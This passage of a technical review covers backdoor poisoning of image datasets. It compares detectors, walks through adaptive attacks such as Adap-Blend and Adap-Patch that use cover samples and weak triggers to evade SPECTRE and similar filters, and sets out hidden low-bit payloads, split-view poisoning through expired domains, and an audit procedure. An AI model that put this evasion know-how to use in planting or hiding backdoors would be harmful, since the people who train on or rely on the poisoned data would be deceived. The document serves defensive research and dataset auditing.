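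In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that attack success after filtering with activation clustering or spectral signatures usually rose with the poisoning rate. They attribute this to the number of poisoned images the filter misses. A detector that finds 98% of poisoned images misses 100 out of 5,000 but only ten out of 500.

Abad and colleagues are more pessimistic about defences in general. They retested 15, including spectral signatures and SCALE-UP, in more than 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only Meta-Sift worked. It tries to select a clean subset of the data, and it cut the attack success rates of BadNets, blending and WaNet to below 1% while keeping accuracy at about 71%. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced accuracy to around 12%. Every other defence left the backdoor working, ruined the model's accuracy or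 failed to finish.

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so they may have underestimated some defences. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose better settings. They also repeated one BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times and found that attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, whereas Yang and colleagues report small variation.

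The largest benchmark, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), is less useful here because it tests methods for repairing a model rather than for finding the poisoned images. Its 122,236 experiments cover attacks including BppAttack, ISSBA, SIG and WaNet.

### The missing LSB tests

None of these comparisons includes a plain LSB payload such as the "Apple" trigger. Wu and colleagues mention LSB triggers in their survey of earlier attacks, but LSB isn't one of the 20 attacks they implemented. BppAttack is the closest substitute, but it isn't very close because it doesn't write the same string into every image.

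*BackdoorBench* and the comparison by Yang and colleagues also omit steganalysis. The nine detectors in that comparison all examine a trained network, so none would detect an abnormal histogram or repeated bit pattern that the network hadn't learned. The 32 defences in *BackdoorBench* include methods based on image frequencies, but no chi-square test, RS analysis or SRNet.

Yang and colleagues also made their comparison before anyone had tested SCR against the checkerboard trigger. In *Checkerboard*, they report that Beatrix couldn't separate the 20 poisoned images from clean images of the target class. PoisonSpot, which tracks how each training image affects the network's weights, did no better. Its suspicion scores run up to about 1, and so many clean images scored between 0.4 and 0.95 that the scores didn't distinguish the poisoned ones.

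Most of the images are also tiny. Even Tiny ImageNet's images are only 64 by 64 pixels, and Tajalli and colleagues shrank their larger photographs to 80 by 80. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of 183 defence papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used ImageNet-1K. Their own ImageNet-1K tests include only one of the five hidden triggers, WaNet.

Image size could change the results in either direction, since in larger photographs a fixed-length payload is harder to learn but steganalysis works better. Testing this wouldn't take much new software, because *BackdoorBench* lets users add a trigger by supplying a function that turns one image into another, and LSB replacement can be written as a very short function.

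## Can an attacker who knows the detector avoid it?

Every detector relies on some difference between poisoned and clean images, and an attacker who knows that difference can try to shrink it. Smooth triggers shrink the difference that frequency detectors use. Attackers have also found ways to reduce the difference in a network's features, but these methods tend to make the backdoor less reliable or require a stronger trigger when the attacker uses it.

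### Cover samples and weaker triggers

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, for an attacker who only contributes training data. In both, the attacker adds the trigger to images from all classes, relabels some of them as the target class and keeps the correct labels on the rest, which are called cover samples. The cover samples keep the poisoned images' features from standing apart from those of clean images. A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify the cover samples, so training pushes it to combine the trigger with the image's content.

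Cover samples also weaken the backdoor. Qi and colleagues compensate by putting weak, partial triggers in the training images and using a stronger trigger when they attack the finished model. The partial triggers differ between images, which helps keep the poisoned images from forming a compact cluster.

| | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in training images | A random half of the 16 pieces of a picture, blended in at 15% strength | One of four patches, partly transparent |
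| Trigger in the attack itself | The whole picture at 20% strength | Two of the four patches, opaque |
| Cover samples per relabelled image | 1 | 2 |

They tested both on CIFAR-10, with a default of 150 relabelled images, or 0.3% of the training set. The middle columns give the share of relabelled images that each detector found.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
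|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blending | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

The SPECTRE column is the most informative because activation clustering and SCAn couldn't find the ordinary blended images either. Poisoning fewer images isn't enough to avoid SPECTRE, which still found 84% of the poisoned images when only 50 were poisoned by ordinary blending.

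Qi and colleagues also varied the number of cover samples in Adap-Blend while keeping the 150 relabelled images:

| Cover samples | Attack success | Found by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Escaping SPECTRE completely lowers the attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points, and adding more than about 200 cover samples only makes the attack worse. The weak training triggers also matter, because when the attacker used cover samples but kept the same full trigger throughout, the attack succeeded only 52.1% of the time and SPECTRE found 28% of the relabelled images.

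The disguise also works less well at higher poisoning rates. Detection improved considerably with 1,000 relabelled images, presumably because the network saw the trigger often enough to learn a strong response to it. Even at the default rate, Qi and colleagues could see a difference between the features of poisoned and clean images when they used their knowledge of which were poisoned. A better detector might find the difference without that knowledge.

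### How later detectors cope

TaCT, the attack by Tang and colleagues, uses cover samples to restrict the trigger to one source class. This makes the attack less flexible, since a trigger for stop signs does not work on any other sign.

Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors on attacks that included TaCT and Adap-Blend. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images found, with a dash where SCAn picked the wrong class. The two blending attacks poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. TaCT poisoned 2% of CIFAR-10 and 0.5% of CIFAR-100.

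| Detector | Blending, CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | TaCT, CIFAR-10 | TaCT, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 92 | 90 | 98 | 3 |
| SCAn | 96 | – | – | – |
| Beatrix | 96 | 41 | 47 | 3 |
| Beatrix + SAM | 73 | 64 | 91 | 18 |
| FLARE | 98 | 1 | 88 | 0 |
| AGPD | 98 | 97 | 95 | 0 |
| Confusion training | 100 | 0 | 83 | 95 |
| SPECTRE | 100 | 83 | 92 | 85 |
| SCR | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

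Switching the attack from blending to Adap-Blend ruins detection by FLARE and confusion training but barely affects PSBD and AGPD. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the defender will run therefore can't rely on Adap-Blend to avoid detection.

SPECTRE's 83% is much higher than the 6.9% that Qi and colleagues measured. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, and they relabelled 500 images instead of 150. Both changes should help the detector.

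SCR caught nearly all the poisoned images, but its false positive rates on CIFAR-10 were highest against Adap-Blend (3.57%) and TaCT (5.94%). For TaCT, SCR wrongly flagged about 2,900 clean images. If they all came from the target class, SCR deleted more than half of that class's clean images.

Yang and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade SCR. They report it in an appendix and don't include it in SCR's average detection rates, so those averages don't measure how well SCR works against an attacker who is trying to avoid it. SCR looks for a shift that many images in one class share, so an attacker might avoid it by using several unrelated triggers for the same target class or by attacking several classes at once. Either method would give the network fewer examples of each trigger, unless the attacker poisoned more images.

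### When the disguise breaks the attack

The adaptive attacks are much less dependable than the original results suggest. Tajalli and colleagues measured these attack success rates on a ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Adap-Blend, 5% poisoned | Adap-Blend, 0.3% poisoned | Adap-Patch, 5% poisoned | Adap-Patch, 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.9% | 87.9% | 30.1% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 82.0% | 66.7% | 3.0% |
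| Tiny ImageNet | 96.4% | 81.6% | 41.6% | 0.3% |
| Imagenette | 94.9% | 54.4% | 20.2% | 0.6% |

Adap-Patch worked well on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the training images poisoned, which is almost exactly the setting Qi and colleagues used. In six of the other seven settings, it succeeded less than half the time.

Oddly, poisoning more of CIFAR-10 made both attacks weaker, possibly because the network can easily memorise a few dozen cover samples per class, but with many more it learns a general rule that pictures with the trigger usually keep their true label. Whatever the reason, a contributor who can't see the victim's network or training settings has no safe way to choose the poisoning rate.

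The stronger trigger at test time is another disadvantage for the attacker. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch typically changes pixel values by about 10 steps in the training images but 31 at test time, and Adap-Blend goes from 12 to 23. At the 0.3% rate, the poisoned training images of Adap-Patch hardly formed a separate cluster, with a silhouette score of 0.05. But the features of test images with the full trigger were still about three quarters as far from those of clean images as in BadNets. Some of the evidence therefore moves from the training set to the test inputs, where a filter on the finished model might catch it.

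### Varying the hidden bits

An attacker who hides a payload in the lowest bits of the pixel values needs some repetition for the network to learn the trigger, but repeating the same string lets a defender find it by comparing images.

Suppose the attacker repeats the payload in only an eighth of a CIFAR-10 image's lowest bit plane, or 384 places, which is roughly where the pairwise comparison of images starts to miss it. In the earlier toy calculation, the payload would raise the network's score by 192, while the picture's own variation would be about 196. A threshold halfway between the typical clean and poisoned scores would misjudge about 31% of images, compared with 8% for a payload that fills the plane. A payload sparse enough to escape the pairwise test is therefore also hard for the network to distinguish from the picture's own variation. The defender has the advantage because it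 can easily read the last bit of every pixel, while the network has to pick up the same signal from the full pixel values.

Using several shared payloads doesn't defeat the pairwise test, so the attacker would have to give every image its own random string. The network could then learn only the general disturbance that random bits cause, which is what the chi-square and RS tests measure. Pibre and colleagues found that even networks built to detect this disturbance did little better than guessing when each image had its own key.

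Neural steganography avoids part of this trade-off. ISSBA's noise varies between images but follows a fixed code that the network can learn. In tests by Qi and colleagues, 150 relabelled images gave a success rate of 95.3%, which suggests that ISSBA doesn't need the 10% poisoning rate of the original experiments. However, its noise is about ten times as strong as a full LSB payload, and the features of a network that learns the code tend to reveal the poisoned images. SPECTRE found all of them in the same tests. ISSBA therefore works well against bit comparisons but poorly against the better feature-based detectors. None of these comparisons includes ISSBA with cover samples, which would be an obvious next step.

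### What statistics rules out

Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses: that an image came from the distribution P of carrier images, or from the distribution Q of altered ones. The distance between them is the relative entropy

D = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible images x. If a detector has a false positive rate α and misses a share β of altered images, then

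α log₂(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) / β) ≤ D

If D is 0.01 bits, any detector that flags 5% of clean images can flag at most about 8% of altered ones. If D is zero, no detector can do better than chance.

The bound limits how good a detector can be, but we may not be able to build one that good. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best possible test compares P(x) with Q(x) directly. But nobody knows P for photographs, so practical detectors use rough models of it.

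Song, Kong and You criticise Cachin's definition of security in *The Study of Security in Steganography Based on K-L Divergence* because security also depends heavily on the number of samples. This is the main weakness for an attacker planting a backdoor, because evidence from independent images adds up. If 1,000 altered images each provide 0.01 bits, together they provide 10 bits, which is enough in principle for very reliable detection.

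That assumes the defender knows which images to combine. When only a small share p of a class is poisoned and the changes are subtle, each image in the class provides about p² as much evidence as an image known to be altered. If 50 of 5,000 images are poisoned, the whole class provides about half as much evidence as one such image. An attack that needs few poisoned images can therefore still be hard to detect.

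The *square-root law* follows from similar reasoning about payload size. If an attacker changes m of an image's N values at random, the evidence from each value grows with (m/N)², so the total over all N values grows with m²/N. The attacker can therefore increase m only in proportion to the square root of N without raising the risk of detection. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image but can safely hold only seven times the payload. Spreading the payload over n images known to be altered reduces the safe amount in each by a factor of √n.

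Under the law, an attacker can't keep filling a fixed share of each image as images get larger without getting caught. Short payloads can still go undetected, and the law doesn't apply to methods that exactly preserve the statistics of clean images. It also assumes new random changes in every image, so a backdoor payload that repeats across images is easier to find than the law implies.

An attacker can't plant a working backdoor and keep D at zero for the dataset as a whole, unless the trigger already works on networks trained on clean data. Suppose an attack produces a working backdoor 90% of the time, and the same trigger works on 1% of networks trained on clean data. Somebody who knew the trigger could train a network on the suspect data, try the trigger, and catch 90% of poisoned datasets with a 1% false-alarm rate. By Cachin's inequality, D between clean and poisoned datasets must then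 be at least 3.2 bits. A real defender doesn't know the trigger and has to search for it.

### Triggers that are natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that everyday objects can act as triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", even though nobody has tampered with the training set. They also planted a backdoor by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and keeping the correct labels. Adding a hat to another animal then pushed the prediction towards "cat".

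Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. For example, a hundred training images of cats in hats could have come from an honest photographer or from an attacker using the hat as a trigger. Each type of detector therefore fails when its assumption is false. The Adap-Patch attack, for instance, breaks the assumption that poisoned and clean images have features that form separate groups, which some detectors rely on.

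This is a strong argument against a universal detector, but it matters less for low-bit payloads. Honest photographers do supply pictures with hats, but a defender can reasonably assume they won't supply 200 different pictures with the same 3,072 low bits.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by how much one more training image with a feature improves the model's output on other images with it:

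s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the average output when the training set contains k images with the feature. Adding a picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, but adding one that contains sky changes almost nothing. A good trigger should be like the rare breed, since a small number of images has to take it from having almost no effect to determining the output.

Their detector works as follows:

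1. Train many models on random subsets of the data.
2. For each image, fit a linear formula that predicts the models' output on it from which other images were in the subset.
3. Search for the group of images that most improve the output on one another, compared with the effect of images outside the group.
4. Repeat the search for several group sizes and delete the images that turn up most often.

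The highest-scoring group of the right size is provably the exact set of poisoned images if the trigger is stronger, by a large enough margin, than every other feature that appears in as many images. The margin depends on how accurate the linear formulas are. But an exact search is impractical, and the defender doesn't know the right size, so the proof doesn't cover the approximate search actually used.

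In eight tests on CIFAR-10, the triggers reduced accuracy on triggered images to between 11% and 76%. Cleaning brought it back to 83–85% every time, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In one test where SPECTRE left accuracy on triggered images at 20%, this method raised it to 85%.

It also required training 100,000 models for each test. At a minute per model, this would take about ten weeks on one machine, so the detector is more useful as a demonstration than as a practical tool.

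The assumption failed in one test, with 5% of the images poisoned. Random halves of the dataset contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, which left the trigger's measured strength close to zero. Training on 30% of the data fixed this, but Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem by using the true list of poisoned images. None of the eight tests used hidden low bits or cover samples, and cover samples would probably reduce a trigger's strength.

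### Undetectable backdoors need control of the training

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power. Their attacker is a dishonest company that trains the model for a customer, so the result does not necessarily apply to an attacker who can only poison the training images.

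One construction adds a checker for digital signatures to an existing classifier. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can verify it. When the input contains a valid signature, the checker changes the classifier's answer. In an image, the signature could sit in the low bits of the pixel values. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the original and altered models disagree. But someone who inspects the model's code might notice the checker.

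The other construction withstands even a full inspection of the weights and training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but draws those numbers from a subtly different distribution, which contains the backdoor key. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

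The attacker doesn't need to alter a training image in either case, so a perfect audit of the dataset would find nothing. The theorem doesn't guarantee undetectability for an attacker who only supplies images to a developer who trains honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues say that data poisoning would probably be detectable, citing the spectral signatures method. That was a reasonable guess, but Adap-Patch has since evaded both that method and SPECTRE.

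*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a better reason to think that poisoning can't achieve the same kind of secrecy. If an attacker plants a secret rule for recognising triggers through the labels of poisoned examples alone, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of their own could run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule this way that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

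Kaneko tested this on four language models with sequences of 16 numbers below 1,024. An easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard one multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's recovered it with 85–93%. For the hard rule, both were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones.

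This generalizes the trade-off for hidden bits, but the theorem has narrow conditions. The triggers in training must come from the same distribution as those in the attack, which excludes Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, and the rule must enter through the labels, which excludes clean-label attacks. The theorem also concerns recovering the rule, not detecting that one exists. Most importantly, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. A poisoned training set contains them, but they are mixed in with clean images and not marked as poisoned.

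## How should a real image dataset be audited?

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the images from the original websites. Someone who takes over one of those websites can change the images without changing the list.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. To estimate its cost, they looked for websites in the lists whose domain names had expired and were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.6% of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity faces.

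Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had expired, but new datasets were also vulnerable. When COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Those domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect the data.

The buyer of a domain controls the pictures but not the labels, which is enough for a clean-label attack. It also allows something close to a dirty-label attack, because the buyer can replace a picture labelled "bird" with one of a truck that carries the trigger.

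### Has anybody done this outside research?

Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different pictures. In CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one such domain, whose new owner returned an advertisement for every request. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious.

The LAION search would probably have missed a faint trigger, though. The original files no longer existed, so the search compared features from a neural network and counted an image as changed only if the similarity fell below 0.99. Rewriting the lowest bits of an image's pixels would hardly change those features.

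Carlini and colleagues didn't poison anything in their LAION work, but INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists it among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning. The other two cases, Microsoft's Tay chatbot and the Pravda network, involve text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) updated its guidance on AI supply chains in March with agencies from seven other countries. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, says adversaries are already poisoning training data but names no victim.

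None of these sources documents a hidden trigger in a real image dataset. This is only weak evidence that there aren't any, since a good backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged and few people have looked.

### What official guidance recommends

The main technical recommendation is to use cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Hashes therefore reveal even the faintest LSB payload, but only if someone computed them before the attacker altered the file.

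NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies, recommends that:

- curators publish a hash of every raw file, and download the files again from time to time to look for changes
- users check each hash when they download a file, and discard files that don't match
- organisations record where data came from in a signed log that nobody can rewrite
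- anyone who permanently crops or resizes an image stores the result as a new entry and documents the change.

The 2026 guidance adds that organisations should keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it. The main weakness of hashes, according to the guidance, is that they cannot detect changes made before publication. If a contributor submits a poisoned image, the curator's hash of it will still be valid.

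Hash checks also reject a lot of good data. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 originals. Websites often recompress and resize their pictures, so a strict check would have rejected 62% of the surviving images. A perceptual hash, which ignores small changes, would keep most of them but would also miss a hidden trigger.

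The maintainers of six of the datasets published hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The maintainers of three large datasets released after the first version of the paper did not publish hashes.

### An audit in order of cost

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first, partly because some of them produce far fewer false alarms than the expensive ones.

| Step | Main cost | What it can miss |
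|---|---|---|
| 1. Check sources, hashes and label counts | Staff time | Images poisoned before anyone hashed them |
| 2. Test each file's bits and histogram | One pass through the files | Smooth waves, warping, payloads scrambled by JPEG, short payloads |
| 3. Compare images with each other | One pass for averages, much more for all pairs | Triggers that differ between images, patterns too rare to show in an average |
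| 4. Train a trial network and examine its features | At least one training run | Triggers that the network didn't learn, multiple target classes, some attacks with cover samples |
| 5. Remove the flagged images and retrain | Another training run | Surviving backdoors, if the auditor has no way to set them off |

Before starting, the auditor should set aside an untouched copy of the files, because resizing or recompressing them destroys evidence. The auditor should also run the second and third steps on the images as the network will receive them, in case a hidden picture appears only after scaling.

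If the records from the first step show who supplied each image, the auditor can later check whether one contributor supplied an unusual share of the flagged images. Suppose a contributor supplied 1% of the dataset and the later tests flag 1,000 images. If those were all false alarms, about ten should come from that contributor. Sixty would be hard to explain by chance, even though no single flagged image proves poisoning. Because contributors supply different kinds of images, the auditor should compare this contributor with others who supplied similar ones.

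A computer can compare every pair of lowest bit planes in CIFAR-10 in perhaps a minute. It can compare 64 bits at a time, so the 1.25 billion pairs take about 60 billion operations. For millions of large photographs, using the class averages is more practical.

For the fourth step, *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports that training a network on CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. The auditor should run at least two detectors that work differently, because every earlier detector that Yang and colleagues compared with SCR missed most of the poisoned images in at least one attack. Training two trial networks is also better than training one, since either might fail to learn the trigger.

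The fifth step is difficult because research papers measure attack success with the attacker's trigger, which an auditor doesn't have. After a dirty-label attack, the auditor can test the retrained network on the flagged images instead. If it still classifies the flagged trucks as birds, the backdoor has probably survived, and if it classifies them as trucks, the removal probably worked. This test doesn't help with clean-label attacks, because a flagged bird should be classified as a bird whether or not the backdoor survived. In that case, the auditor would have to work out the trigger from the flagged images and add it to pictures from other classes.

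### Most of the flagged images may be clean

SCR, the best detector in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, found 99.7% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and flagged 2% of the clean ones. The table applies those rates to datasets of 50,000 images that contain different numbers of poisoned images.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned images | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are clean |
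|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 2,493 | 950 | 28% |
| 1% | 500 | 499 | 990 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 50 | 999 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 99.5% |

If 0.01% of the images in a dataset are poisoned, an inspector would have to look at about 200 flagged images to find a poisoned one. Such low rates matter because some attacks work at them. For example, the checkerboard attack succeeded 74% of the time with a single poisoned image.

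The bottom rows are also optimistic. All the CIFAR-10 tests used poisoning rates of at least 1% of the training set, and a handful of poisoned images may not shift their class enough for SCR to examine it. In that case SCR would flag nothing, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the dataset was clean.

An auditor can sometimes detect poisoning from the number of flagged images alone. If a detector flags exactly 2% of clean images, a clean dataset of 50,000 images should produce 1,000 flags, give or take about 31. Five hundred poisoned images would stand out clearly, but 50 would not.

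An auditor can only estimate a detector's false positive rate. If the true rate is 2%, a test on 300 trusted images should produce about six flags, and the estimated rate will have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Over 50,000 images, that error amounts to about 400 flags, so even 500 poisoned images could go unnoticed in the total.

A second test helps much more. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, 20 of the 1,000 clean images would fail both tests, and at a poisoning rate of 0.01% about one in five of the images that fail both would be poisoned. Two detectors that examine the same network's features tend to make the same mistakes, since both are likely to flag unusual photographs. A bit comparison and a feature-based detector should be closer to independent.

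### What removal does to the backdoor and to accuracy

Deleting clean images by mistake does little harm. Yang and colleagues removed everything that SCR flagged, trained new networks and averaged the results over all their attacks. For comparison, they deleted the same number of images from each class at random and, in a separate test, exactly the poisoned images.

| Dataset | What they removed | Attack success | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the target class |
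|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random images | 93.56% | 94.58% | 92.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Images flagged by SCR | 0.54% | 94.61% | 92.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Exactly the poisoned images | 1.11% | 94.87% | 95.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random images | 66.52% | 74.34% | 74.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Images flagged by SCR | 0.08% | 74.75% | 86.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Exactly the poisoned images | 0.20% | 74.62% | 89.89% |
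| Tiny ImageNet | Random images | 59.59% | 62.87% | 67.56% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Images flagged by SCR | 0.12% | 63.11% | 85.78% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Exactly the poisoned images | 1.12% | 62.98% | 88.22% |

The attack succeeded slightly less often after SCR than after perfect removal, probably because SCR also deletes many clean images of the target class. The new network therefore predicts that class a little less often, with or without a trigger. The lower accuracy on the target class fits this explanation.

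If the only aim is a safe model, an auditor can delete suspect images liberally unless the flagged class is rare or important. Losing a fifth of the frog images in CIFAR-10 is harmless, but losing a fifth of the images of a rare tumour might not be.

### Where do the clean reference images come from?

SCR and many other detectors need images that the auditor knows to be clean. Taking some from the suspect dataset and having people look at them is an easy but risky way to get these images.

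Zeng and colleagues tested this in the study of professional annotators mentioned earlier. For each of the 16 attacks, three annotators inspected a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which were poisoned.

| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Labels and images | 10 | 10.8% |
| Images only | 5 | More than 86% |

The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images, so for attacks that leave the labels correct, they flagged poisoned images only slightly more often than clean ones. If such an attack poisons 10% of a class, about 9.5% of the images that pass inspection are still poisoned. People might do better with images larger than 32 by 32 pixels, which the study didn't test, but enlarging an image wouldn't make changes to its lowest bits visible.

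Picking reference images at random is risky too. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image. For a random sample of 30 images from a target class that is 9% poisoned, the chance is 94%.

When Zeng and colleagues put one BadNets image among the frequency-based detector's 100 reference images, the share of poisoned images the detector found fell from 99.95% to 3.11%. The detector learns what clean images look like from its references, so it presumably learned to treat the trigger as normal.

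The other four defences in the study were less fragile. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, failed when 3% of the reference set was poisoned, and a method for training on mislabelled data lost about nine points of accuracy when 20% of its references were mislabelled. Han and colleagues overstate the result when they describe all five defences as collapsing with less than 1% of the reference set poisoned.

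If no trusted source exists, the auditor can try to extract a clean subset automatically, but the simple methods are unreliable. One picks the images closest to a typical member of each class, as reconstructed from a trained network. Against a clean-label attack called Narcissus, all 100 images it picked for the target class were poisoned.

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, relies on the idea that a network trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones:

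1. Train a classifier together with a small second network that gives each training image a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Adjust the second network so that the classifier, which learns mostly from high-weight images, has a high loss on the low-weight ones.
3. Repeat this with several pairs of networks, and score randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image.
4. Average the weights and keep the highest-scoring images in each class.

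In each of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, all 1,000 selected images were clean. The frequency-based detector found 88.5% of BadNets images using those images as references, compared with 89.3% using references known to be clean and 44.9% using random ones.

Meta-Sift is a good way to get a small reference set, but it isn't a substitute for a detector. When Han and colleagues used it in reverse, deleting the 1,000 images it ranked least likely to be clean, they removed at most 105 of 500 poisoned images. None of the twelve attacks hid its trigger in the low bits. A network that hasn't learned such a trigger shouldn't do badly on a correctly labelled image because of it.

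The safest references are photographs that the auditor's own organisation took or bought separately, as long as they resemble the suspect data. If none are available, the auditor can run the bit comparisons on the references as well, and repeat the detection with a second reference set that shares no images with the first. If the two runs flag very different images, at least one of the reference sets is unreliable.

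### Using images known to be poisoned

Investigators sometimes find a few images that are definitely poisoned. Most detectors don't use such images, but SAGE (Han et al., 2026) is designed to. For CIFAR-10, it uses only 22 verified images by default, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

SAGE computes features with a network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, so the suspect images can't influence it. It then gives each suspect image the score

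g = Σ exp(τsⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

where sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the suspect image and verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes images with a score of at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the 20 clean examples. If its similarity to each of the two poisoned examples is 0.9, its score is 0.83 and SAGE removes it. At a similarity of 0.7 to the poisoned examples, its score is 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

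SAGE did best against attacks that use no trigger and aim to make the network misclassify one particular test image. In every such test on CIFAR-10, it found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, although 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean. It was less effective against clean-label backdoors. The table gives attack success rates after cleaning, with 10% of the target class poisoned. The three "Wicked" attacks use familiar triggers but choose carefully which images to poison.

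| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 34% |

SAGE clearly outperforms the other three methods on the Wicked attacks, but it was given two confirmed poisoned images that they didn't have. A backdoor that works a third of the time is also still serious. FLARE reduced attack success to 10% or less on all four attacks, but it deleted so much data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

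The clean examples have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of taking two per class, the number of clean images deleted rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. They didn't test what happens if a supposedly clean example is poisoned, or if an attacker makes the poisoned images unlike each other.

SAGE also seems a poor choice for LSB triggers. Detectors that train on the suspect data work because training amplifies the trigger, but SAGE's network is not trained on the trigger, so nothing makes it sensitive to a change of one or two steps in pixel value. An investigator who has two images with the same hidden payload can find it by comparing their bits, then search the other files for those bits, which is easier and more reliable than using SAGE.

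### Images with captions instead of classes

Datasets such as LAION-400M pair each image with free text, so they may have no classes to split, average or compare. This rules out activation clustering, SCAn and SCR in their usual form. SCR's 2026 results depend on having 30 clean images for each class, and nobody can supply those for every subject a web caption might mention. SAGE's score doesn't use class labels, but its false alarms depended on covering all the classes, which is just as hard here.

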